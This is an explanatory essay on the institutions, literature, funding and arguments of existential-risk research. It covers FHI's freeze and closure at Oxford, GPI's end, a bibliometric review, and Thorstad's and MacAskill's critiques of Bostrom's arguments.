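The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped to create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Price held the university's Bertrand Russell chair. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was FHI's administrator at the time, did much of the early work of setting up the centre and became its first executive director. He did both jobs for a while.

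Sandberg calls the two centres siblings, and their members often worked together. In September 2014, for instance, they held a workshop on biological security at the German Foreign Ministry in Berlin. But the centres had different structures. FHI followed the judgement of one director, who was already an established philosopher. CSER had a board of professors from several disciplines, most of whom had not worked on existential risk, and Ó hÉigeartaigh says he was too junior to impose a vision on them. Having this board probably made CSER less distinctive in its early years, but it also gave senior people elsewhere in Cambridge a reason to care whether the centre survived.

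The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016, with Oxford among its partners, and reunited the two kinds of research. Its members studied bias, privacy and the portrayal of AI in fiction as well as the long-term risks of very capable machines.

In the United States, researchers often worked outside universities. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, in 2011. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that began in the Boston area in 2014, organised the conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017 where FHI's researchers met leading AI scientists. ALLFED, the engineer David Denkenberger's organisation, studies how to feed people if soot or dust blocks the sun, and Sandberg joined its board.

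American universities came to the subject later and on a smaller scale. Russell started a centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on AI that people can control. Two professors and a group of students set up an existential risks initiative at Stanford in 2019. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory is more closely tied to the field's prehistory, since its director, the physicist Daniel Holz, also chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock.

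### Inside FHI

At its height, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Bostrom wanted to protect them from the routine demands of academic life. They did not have to teach, and they felt less and less pressure to publish in journals as donors who set fewer conditions replaced research councils and insurers. They held few planning meetings and spent their time in discussion around a central room they had lined with whiteboards. The topics ranged from AI safety to what music would be like in a world with two dimensions of time.

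Researchers at FHI had freedom but little job security. Oxford made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and then decided whom to keep. Sandberg estimates that about 30% of those it hired got an extension. He defends the short contracts as a way to take chances on unusual people and discourage careerists. They must also have discouraged some good researchers with children or mortgages. Sandberg blames the university's rules, and its preference for conventional academic careers, for making it hard to hire people from under-represented groups.

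From 2018 the institute also trained newcomers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, ran a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years to find a subject, and a scholarship scheme supported doctoral students in fields from law to zoology. Sandberg explains that applicants for ordinary posts had too often kept to narrow topics and shown little interest in connecting their work to other people's.

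Bostrom usually arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and colleagues took care not to interrupt him. Tanya Singh, who held senior administrative jobs at FHI for five years and was his assistant for part of that time, told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times. Bostrom spent little time on office conversation or on dealing with the Faculty of Philosophy. This did not matter much when FHI was a small group funded by a benefactor's grant, but it mattered a good deal for a group of 40 that needed the faculty's approval whenever it hired someone or accepted money.

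### The freeze

Starting in 2020, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. It allowed occasional exceptions, which the institute had to negotiate. Senior researchers left, and so did most of the younger ones as their contracts ended. FHI's AI governance programme, by then its largest team, became an independent organisation in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In 2022 the institute lost the ability to update its website. By the time Singh left that June, its headcount was back to its 2017 level.

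Nobody has explained the freeze in public. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a 2024 report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, said the faculty's reasons were still unknown and asked readers not to guess. Every former member of FHI whom Ough interviewed believed the freeze was meant to throttle the institute. Several told him that relations had grown worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. The former members' belief about the faculty's motives is sincere but unconfirmed. There is much better evidence for the restrictions and their effects.

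The evidence for bureaucratic obstruction is strong. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and they adopted "the Oxford" as a joke unit for that amount of work. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit of FHI led a forecasting project that advised several governments. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because it would have gone to software engineers outside Oxford, and the forecasts never appeared. A large part of FHI's biggest grant was also never spent.

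The case for the faculty is also strong, and it comes mostly from people who worked at FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote on an online forum that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible if it followed the right process or told the right person. FHI had been causing the administrator a lot of extra work by skipping those steps. Smaller irritations continued for years. Staff used Gmail when the university wanted them to use Outlook, and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill.

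Sandberg accepts part of the blame in a section of his report headed "Where we failed". He writes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. Its members made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford because they misjudged how people would take their messages. They also kept the informal habits of a small group for too long after FHI had grown large.

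Cotton-Barratt had made similar criticisms from inside. He resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of the institute's allies. His tone was conciliatory and he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but he called Bostrom a bad delegator who communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it had "set us back administratively by about a year". FHI also asked its largest donor to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and according to staff the university did not take this well.

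The quarrels stemmed from a disagreement about what research is for. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom complained that the faculty planned as if it would always need one person to teach ancient philosophy, and would replace that person with another 40 years later. He wanted to hire quickly and change subject when the world changed. But a philosophy faculty has students to teach and good reason to expect that it will still be teaching Plato. Its administrators were also processing visas, contracts and foreign grants for a group made up mostly of non-philosophers.

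In a discussion thread about the closure, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathised with Oxford because they thought FHI's research had become hard to tell apart from activism by the end. They also thought a paper proposing a new British institute for biological security did not belong in a university. Another participant replied that social scientists recommend policies all the time, many of them more controversial. That seems right, and there is no public evidence that the faculty objected to any particular paper.

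### The email and the end

In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, on the edge of the city, which it shared with GPI and several effective altruist charities. The move made intellectual sense but probably did not help FHI's standing in the university. In the summer of 2022 people from the building, including some of FHI's staff, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. His company collapsed that autumn, and millions of customers learned that he had deceived them. The scandal also damaged the reputations of the people and groups he had supported.

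In January 2023, Bostrom learned that someone was about to publish an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. Torres had found it. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom had written that Black people are "more stupid" than white people and that he thought this was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how he expected others to take the remark. He published the email himself with an apology in which he repudiated it as "disgusting" and said he had apologised within a day of sending it.

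The apology made things worse for some readers. Bostrom attributed differences in cognitive ability to unequal access to education, food and health care, but wrote only that whether genes also play a part was not his area of expertise. Some of his colleagues disapproved of the text. According to the student newspaper Cherwell, Torres described FHI's work as a "noxious ideology" and as "eugenics on steroids". The email is good evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write at 23, but weaker evidence about the research of several dozen people over two decades, which needs to be judged on its content. The email did, however, make FHI's roots in transhumanism much harder to defend.

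Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues, which left FHI without a director for about seven months. Staff who asked the university about the institute's future learned that only the director could discuss it. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he went back to work.

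The controversy over the email cannot have caused the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier. Someone Oxford had consulted in a review of FHI's position wrote in the same discussion thread that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. It could still have driven away allies when the institute most needed them. To resolve the situation, FHI's senior members considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, leaving the university, or bringing in a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research. Talks with the physicists made some progress before they failed. FHI's staff suspect that the philosophers sabotaged the transfer, but none has published proof.

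Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to collect his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and, when he asked, that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not disputed this. It said in a public statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research, and it recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field".

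The reason Bostrom reports, a lack of capacity, is more believable than his former colleagues tend to allow. Sandberg himself partly attributes the unspent grant to the faculty's limited capacity for hiring. But lack of capacity does not explain why the faculty kept FHI frozen for more than three years instead of letting it leave or closing it, which left its staff without a working institute or a decision about its future.

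FHI began with a three-year grant and lasted nineteen years. Bostrom has described its end in two ways. The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* quotes a statement in which he spoke of growing pressure to conform and "a death by bureaucracy". Shortly before the closure, he had written on his website that support for such work was now much broader and that FHI had "basically served out its purpose". The forum user barkbellowroar copied that passage and correctly took it as a sign that the institute was finished. At a farewell gathering, Ord told his colleagues that its death had been "overdetermined".

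### Why GPI closed too

For some years GPI seemed to prove that the faculty could accept this kind of research. The two institutes belonged to the same faculty and shared some donors and, for a time, a building, yet GPI kept hiring while FHI could not. Ough describes GPI as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". Its researchers published in leading philosophy journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and its affiliated economists published in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. GPI ran 20 academic workshops, and former members of its programme for aspiring economists won places at universities including Stanford, MIT and Chicago. GPI also employed David Thorstad, who wrote some of the most careful criticism of the longtermist case for reducing existential risk.

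The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) nevertheless closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI and in the same year that its members published a large collection of essays on longtermism with Oxford University Press. The institute's *History of GPI* lists its achievements and research agendas but gives no reason for the closure, and neither its staff nor the university seems to have published one elsewhere. There was no public scandal or reported freeze.

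Greaves had handed over the directorship of GPI to the economist Eva Vivalt, who explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job. Vivalt later resigned for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales became acting director. Funding for this kind of work had also become harder to find, although Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had awarded GPI a further £2.4 million after an earlier grant in February 2023. Changes of leadership and dependence on donors could each have contributed to the closure. Without a statement from those who made the decision, it would be wrong to assume that the faculty forced GPI to close or that its money ran out.

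GPI's conventional work probably spared it the treatment FHI received, but it still closed. This weakens a popular lesson from FHI's story, that a centre can secure its place by publishing in good journals and following administrative procedures.

Their old neighbour, the Uehiro Centre, did better. In October 2024, six months after FHI closed, it left the Faculty of Philosophy and became an institute of Oxford's Humanities Division, the larger body to which the faculty belongs. The university's announcement, *Oxford Humanities launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues*, credits a new gift from the same Japanese foundation. So Oxford was willing to give an interdisciplinary group of ethicists more independence from the philosophy faculty, which is much of what FHI had wanted. But the Uehiro ethicists run a successful master's course and had stayed on good terms with the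 faculty for two decades. In the year to April 2026, the Uehiro Oxford Institute took on five postdoctoral researchers and received 46 visitors. It still occupies Littlegate House, and now lists among its highlights the Parfit Memorial Lecture, a series on global priorities that GPI used to organise.

### Where the field is in late 2026

Cambridge is now the main university home of existential risk research in Britain. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre both belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, so ethicists of present-day AI and researchers on global catastrophe are in the same organisation again. CSER's new director, S. M. Amadae, is a political theorist who has written about game theory and nuclear strategy. Cambridge also offers a master's course in global risk and resilience. Bostrom protected his staff from duties such as teaching, but students bring fees, and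 a university finds it harder to close a course than a research group on short contracts.

The work continues at Oxford in smaller, separate efforts. Ord studies AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, whose founding benefactor also funded FHI. Several of GPI's philosophers still publish on its questions from ordinary academic posts at Oxford and elsewhere. Sandberg has joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, which studies a subject close to FHI's original one. Bostrom now works under the name of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

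Many others have left universities. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as a programme at FHI, is now an independent non-profit. Forethought, a research group with roots in the same Oxford circle, is also an independent non-profit and now focuses on the arrival of very advanced AI. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safer AI. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at FHI, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to its rival Anthropic.

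These employers can hire in weeks, and the AI companies offer computing power and access to unreleased models that no philosophy faculty could match. But an AI company pays its researchers to study the dangers of its own product. Philip Kitcher's doubt about the independence of the genome project's ethicists applies at least as well to these researchers. Companies also have no equivalent of the academic freedom that universities owe even to researchers they find inconvenient.

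## How large is the literature, who writes it and who pays?

The literature on existential risk is hard to measure because researchers at companies and non-profits, and some at universities, often publish on websites and forums instead of in journals. The most thorough attempt is a bibliometric review (a study that counts and maps publications) that Jehn and colleagues published in July 2025. All of them had worked on the subject, and Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, paid for the review. They still reported several unflattering findings about the field.

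### How the review worked

In July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for the phrases "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full text. They found 3,437 documents, many of them irrelevant because people also write about existential risks to an industry or a single patient.

The team sorted the results using bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as similar if they cite the same works. Suppose one paper is about growing mushrooms after a nuclear war and another is about making protein from microbes after a volcanic eruption. Neither cites the other and they share few technical terms, but if their reference lists overlap, they probably belong to the same line of research. A shared reference counts for less when many papers cite it. If both papers cite Bostrom's 2002 article, and 200 papers in the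 collection cite it, it adds 1/200 to the link between them. A shared reference to a report on farming in dim light that only four papers cite adds 1/4.

Software then grouped the most strongly linked documents. About half of the documents had no link to the main body and dropped out. The team also removed weakly linked documents, very small groups and any group that most team members judged off-topic. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

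They checked the unconnected half by hand and found relevant work, including some of the best-known criticism of the field, such as a 2021 critique by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Kemp also co-wrote the review. Some of these papers may have been left out only because OpenAlex's reference lists were incomplete. But a method that defines a field by shared references will also tend to miss critics who draw on other literatures.

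### Ten clusters and a gap

The first cluster, "Foundations", contains definitions and general arguments. The others cover AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. AI accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change for slightly less.

Some clusters concern existential risk much more closely than others. The food researchers built directly on the foundational papers, and since 2015 they have studied how to feed people when the sun is blocked or the power grid fails. Most of the pandemic papers use "existential risk" loosely to mean a grave danger. In the climate cluster, only two papers examine what an existential risk from climate change would be. Much of the transhumanism cluster responds to Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's argument that people should use biology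 to make themselves more moral, partly to avoid catastrophe. The count of 1,105 therefore overstates the number of papers about existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

Jehn and colleagues found that annual output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though the yearly totals still include some false hits. Total output dipped in 2020 while papers on pandemics increased, probably because researchers turned to Covid-19.

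Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, which is odd for a field that traces its origins to the atomic bomb. The team's explanation is that specialists in nuclear war had an established literature decades before anyone wrote of "existential risk", and have rarely needed to cite the newer one. The food researchers do discuss nuclear war, but mostly as a reason for their work. By contrast, when Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers whose results the review reports, searched the United Nations digital library for existential hazards, 69% of the mentions they found concerned nuclear war. Asteroids and the collapse of ecosystems are also largely missing from the clusters. The team finds the gap on ecosystems more surprising, since asteroid impacts are known to be very unlikely.

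### Who writes it

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60% of the publications. About 75% of authors are men, rising to about 85% in the food cluster. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters are close to evenly balanced. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have written the most. A small group produces most of the work in the foundations and food clusters, but not in the others. People in the field know each other, and Baum and Denkenberger both commented on drafts of the review. Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković are the most cited, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is cited more than any of the field's founding texts.

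The field has no journal of its own. *Futures* comes closest, but it mainly publishes work from the foundations cluster, while *AI & Society* publishes work on AI and on reasoning about risk. The few regular conferences are nearly all held in Britain or the United States, so a researcher in Nairobi or Jakarta has no obvious way to join the field. Jehn and colleagues would like a new open-access journal but concede that the field may be too small to support one.

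Some of these figures are rough. Software assigned each author a gender based on their first name, with only male and female as options. The search missed relevant work that uses neither phrase, including one of Jehn's own papers, on seaweed as food after a nuclear war. It also missed most technical research on AI safety, which tends to appear on forums.

The choice of catalogue makes an even larger difference. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a report for two international bodies, searched the commercial catalogue Scopus for English-language work up to 2024. They found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", which is at most 586 documents in total, or about a sixth of what OpenAlex returned. In Web of Science they found 244 and 76. But their geographical results agree with the review's. The United States and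 Britain accounted for 64.8% of the publications, and Africa for 1.1%.

### TERRA and the dung beetles

A group based at CSER had earlier tried to count relevant papers regardless of the terms the papers used. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's bibliography, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). The group searched Scopus for a long list of phrases, including "doomsday" and "end of the world", and asked volunteers to judge the results from titles and abstracts. A relevant paper had to be about a danger that could kill roughly ten million people or more. The organisers invited anyone who assessed at least 500 papers to become a co-author.

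By the end of August 2018, 51 volunteers had assessed 10,001 papers, and at least one person had judged 2,313 of them relevant. But even these interested readers often disagreed about where the field ends. Of the 5,961 papers that two or more people had assessed, at least one person judged 1,722 relevant, but at least two people did so for only 628. If the same proportion held for all 10,001 papers, about 1,050 would meet the stricter standard.

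The group also trained a neural network on these judgements to pick out new papers. At its most inclusive setting, it caught about 96% of the relevant papers in a test, but three-quarters of the papers it selected were irrelevant. People therefore still check each paper before it enters the main bibliography. The project has issued monthly updates since June 2019, according to CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*. CSER's *Machine Learning* puts the backlog at 1,133 papers that the network has selected but nobody has assessed, of which about 238 are probably relevant.

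Shackelford and colleagues offered their total in answer to a remark that people in the field like to repeat, that scholars have written more about dung beetles than about human extinction. The remark goes back to 2002, when Bostrom complained, without giving figures, that scholars had studied the dung fly more than they had studied existential risks. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) has a chart, this time including dung beetles, of how many papers Scopus listed on various topics in August 2012.

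A later check supported the comparison. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used Google Scholar in February 2019 to search for work published since 2018. It reports 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction", or 940 with "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" included. Risk papers outnumbered dung beetle papers only after the author added terms such as "gamma ray burst" and changed the search settings, and many of the extra papers were unrelated physics.

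The remark is true of research on human extinction as such, at least for the years people have checked, but it is misleading as a measure of how much research might help to prevent extinction. The count would leave out a virologist working on vaccines and most specialists in nuclear war. Bostrom wrote in a note to the 2013 chart that "a great deal of academic literature" deals with individual existential risks, but people who repeat the beetle comparison never seem to mention the note.

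### Who pays

Sandberg lists FHI's main sources of money in his final report.

| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, second round | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, the reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
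| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

According to Sandberg, 60% of the institute's money between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. That split appears to leave out research grants such as the European one for the enhancement project. The institute relied heavily on one benefactor's school in its first decade and on one foundation, Open Philanthropy, after that. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was about three times as large as the combined amount the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given by 2016, and was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

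CSER has drawn on a wider range of charities. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for TERRA, and the David and Claudia Harding Foundation supported several of the people who built it. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a grant of $1 million, which allowed CSER to offer its next director a five-year post. According to the notice, the centre could not have recruited a director without it. Jaan Tallinn helped to found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, so this grant also came from an organisation with ties to the centre.

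At GPI, part of Open Philanthropy's £2.4 million for running costs passed through Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations.

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year. For most of that year it looked likely to become the field's second very large donor. Nick Beckstead, who led it, had worked at FHI and then at Open Philanthropy. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Some recipients had already hired people or left other jobs. Those who had received their money faced the possibility that FTX's creditors might ask for it back.

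Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, remains the dominant funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has separate funds for AI and for biological security, and a third for work on catastrophic risk that fits neither. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* puts the third fund's total at more than 250 grants and $400 million. The money pays for academic research and fellowships, as well as career changes and strengthening the effective altruism movement. The foundation also gives a little money to university teaching, such as $110,000 for courses on existential risk at MIT.

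Academics who work on AI can still apply for large grants. *Request for Proposals*, a Coefficient Giving call on AI governance that closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Other donors tend to give less. In October 2026 Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, funded talks on nuclear risks in space and on AI and nuclear weapons. The grants were $80,000 and $100,000, which is useful for a workshop but would not keep a research centre open.

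The US genome institute funded the genome project's ethicists under a very different arrangement. It spent $23.5 million on ELSI in 2023 alone, nearly as much as the total in the table above. Existential risk research is no longer poorly funded by comparison, since $400 million would pay for ELSI at that rate for about 17 years. But a handful of people decide where most of the field's money goes, and critics argue that donors and researchers who share an outlook have narrowed what it studies.

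ELSI researchers also depend on one main funder, but their money comes from a public budget, and Congress would have to change the law to remove ELSI's guaranteed share. Bankman-Fried's fund, by contrast, was gone within days of his company's failure.

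## Which arguments did existential-risk researchers develop, and do they hold?

An argument about how many people could live in the future did much to attract donors to the field. Researchers at FHI also studied what happens when many people can each take the same dangerous step, when true information is better left unpublished, and whether some future invention could wreck any civilisation that makes it. Some of these arguments are stronger than others.

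### The size of the future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with the observation that most starlight goes unused. He supposed that each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support ten billion people. On that assumption, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

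Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the largest total of human well-being should care far more about safety than about how fast technology develops, even though the argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can now influence would last years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

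Ten years later, Bostrom set out the premises more fully in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. He also borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second rules out everything that could come afterwards.

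Bostrom derived from this a rule he called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people trying to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepted that morality has other aims.

Bostrom's simpler calculation is easy to check. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ lives, which matches his figure of a hundred million.

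His larger calculation contains a mistake. He estimates that there could be 10⁵² lives if future minds run on computers spread among the stars, and gives this estimate a 1% chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. Reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save an expected 10³⁰ lives. The printed text gives a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion.

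The slip understates Bostrom's case, so correcting it strengthens his conclusion. But it is troubling that an error this large makes no practical difference. With numbers this big, almost any effect on extinction risk, however small or doubtful, outweighs anything people could do for those alive now.

Whether to accept this argument depends partly on four ethical questions that Beckstead lists in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*. Beckstead answers that it is important that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing adds no less than the one before, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value even in one-off gambles with tiny chances and enormous stakes. Many people would disagree with at least one of these answers, most often the last.

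The argument for preventing extinction is weaker for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. In 2003, when there were about six billion people, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life, a loss he considered similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, extinction is one very important problem among several, unless people alive today have a real chance of living long enough to enjoy the distant future.

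### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2023) raises the most damaging objection in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that people should maximise expected value, then asks how long humanity is likely to last.

Suppose each century of human life has value v, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. Multiplying each of these by v and adding them up gives the expected value of the future, v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, this equals 4v, the value of only four centuries.

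If someone removes this century's risk entirely, humanity is sure of this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total rises from 4v to 5v, a gain of v. If the risk is 0.1% a century, the total rises from 999v to 1,000v, again a gain of v.

With Bostrom's figure of a billion people alive at a time, a century of human life amounts to a billion lives, which is worth a great deal but is far less than his total of 10¹⁶. His total requires humanity to last for ten million centuries. At a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving even a hundred centuries is about one in five billion. In Thorstad's model, a higher risk makes the future that could be saved much shorter. This challenges the assumption, common among people who think the danger is very high, that greater danger makes preventing extinction more important.

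He tries several changes to the model that favor Bostrom. If people could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain at 20% risk would still be only five-ninths of v. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk can be very valuable, but only when risk is low. For example, if a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v at 20% risk and 49,950v at 0.2%.

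The best reply is that the risk won't stay the same. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have gained the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If they survive this period, they may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad agrees that a later fall in risk could restore Bostrom's conclusion, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the dangerous period carries a 20% risk per century.

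| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

These figures come from Thorstad and match his formula, although one sentence in the penultimate draft of his paper mistakenly has 160 instead of 16.

He doubts that anyone has shown why the risk should fall so far and so soon. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would protect at most about twenty times as many people as they do. That might make it care twenty times as much about extinction, but the argument requires a far larger change.

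Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he objects that the argument makes consumption the main source of danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. He also objects that it depends on societies spending the right amount on safety.

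Others hope to settle space. A colony on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid, but these writers think natural disasters are a very small part of the danger. Thorstad thinks an engineered disease or a hostile AI able to defeat everyone on Earth would probably reach Mars too.

His paper leaves out the version of the reply that now matters most, in which a very capable AI ends the dangerous period by bringing the other risks under control. He explains in a note that this version raises too many questions for one paper. That is fair, but the omission is a large one because many of the people he is arguing with hold this view.

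A defender of Bostrom can also appeal to uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in ten million per century. If it does, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160,000 centuries, and a 1% chance of that is still worth 1,600 centuries. The expected value is huge again, but almost all of it comes from an unlikely scenario. Anyone who answered no to Beckstead's last question has reason to resist this argument.

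Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats the possible size of the future as enough to show that preventing extinction has overriding importance. They also need to argue that the risk will soon fall almost to nothing. His model does not weaken the case for protecting people who are alive now. In a world of about eight billion people, cutting the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives. He accepts that some efforts may be worth making for that reason alone.

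### Survival or a better future?

Since 2025, longtermists have been arguing among themselves about whether preventing extinction should come first. William MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) gives an illustration close to his own views, in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise the future's expected value from 8% to 10% of the best feasible, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the chance of survival unchanged, would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these figures, falling short of the best future is a problem 36 times as large as failing to survive.

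Even if a problem is large, people may not be able to do much about it, and nobody has a reliable way to raise that 10%. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. The 10% is also a guess about how civilisations that don't exist yet would compare with an ideal that he says nobody can describe.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) challenge Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, with a hypothetical case. Terrorists could soon use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But the government would be somewhat authoritarian and would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Humanity would have a 99% chance of the future's full value without the government, and a guaranteed 95% of that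 value with it. Maxipok recommends the government, even though the expected value is higher without it.

Bostrom's rule would be safe to follow if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. He has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all improve until they approach the best one. MacAskill and Assadi find this implausible, because an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Groups with different values might also divide up the stars, so that some parts of the future went well and others badly.

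Their example is a convincing objection to treating maxipok as the only rule, though Bostrom had called it a rule of thumb. The harder problem is whether anything short of a catastrophe can make a difference that lasts for millions of years, which Hutchinson (2026) doubts in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* She points out that the effects of most human actions disappear within centuries, often within years, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital officials could copy themselves and check the copies against the original.

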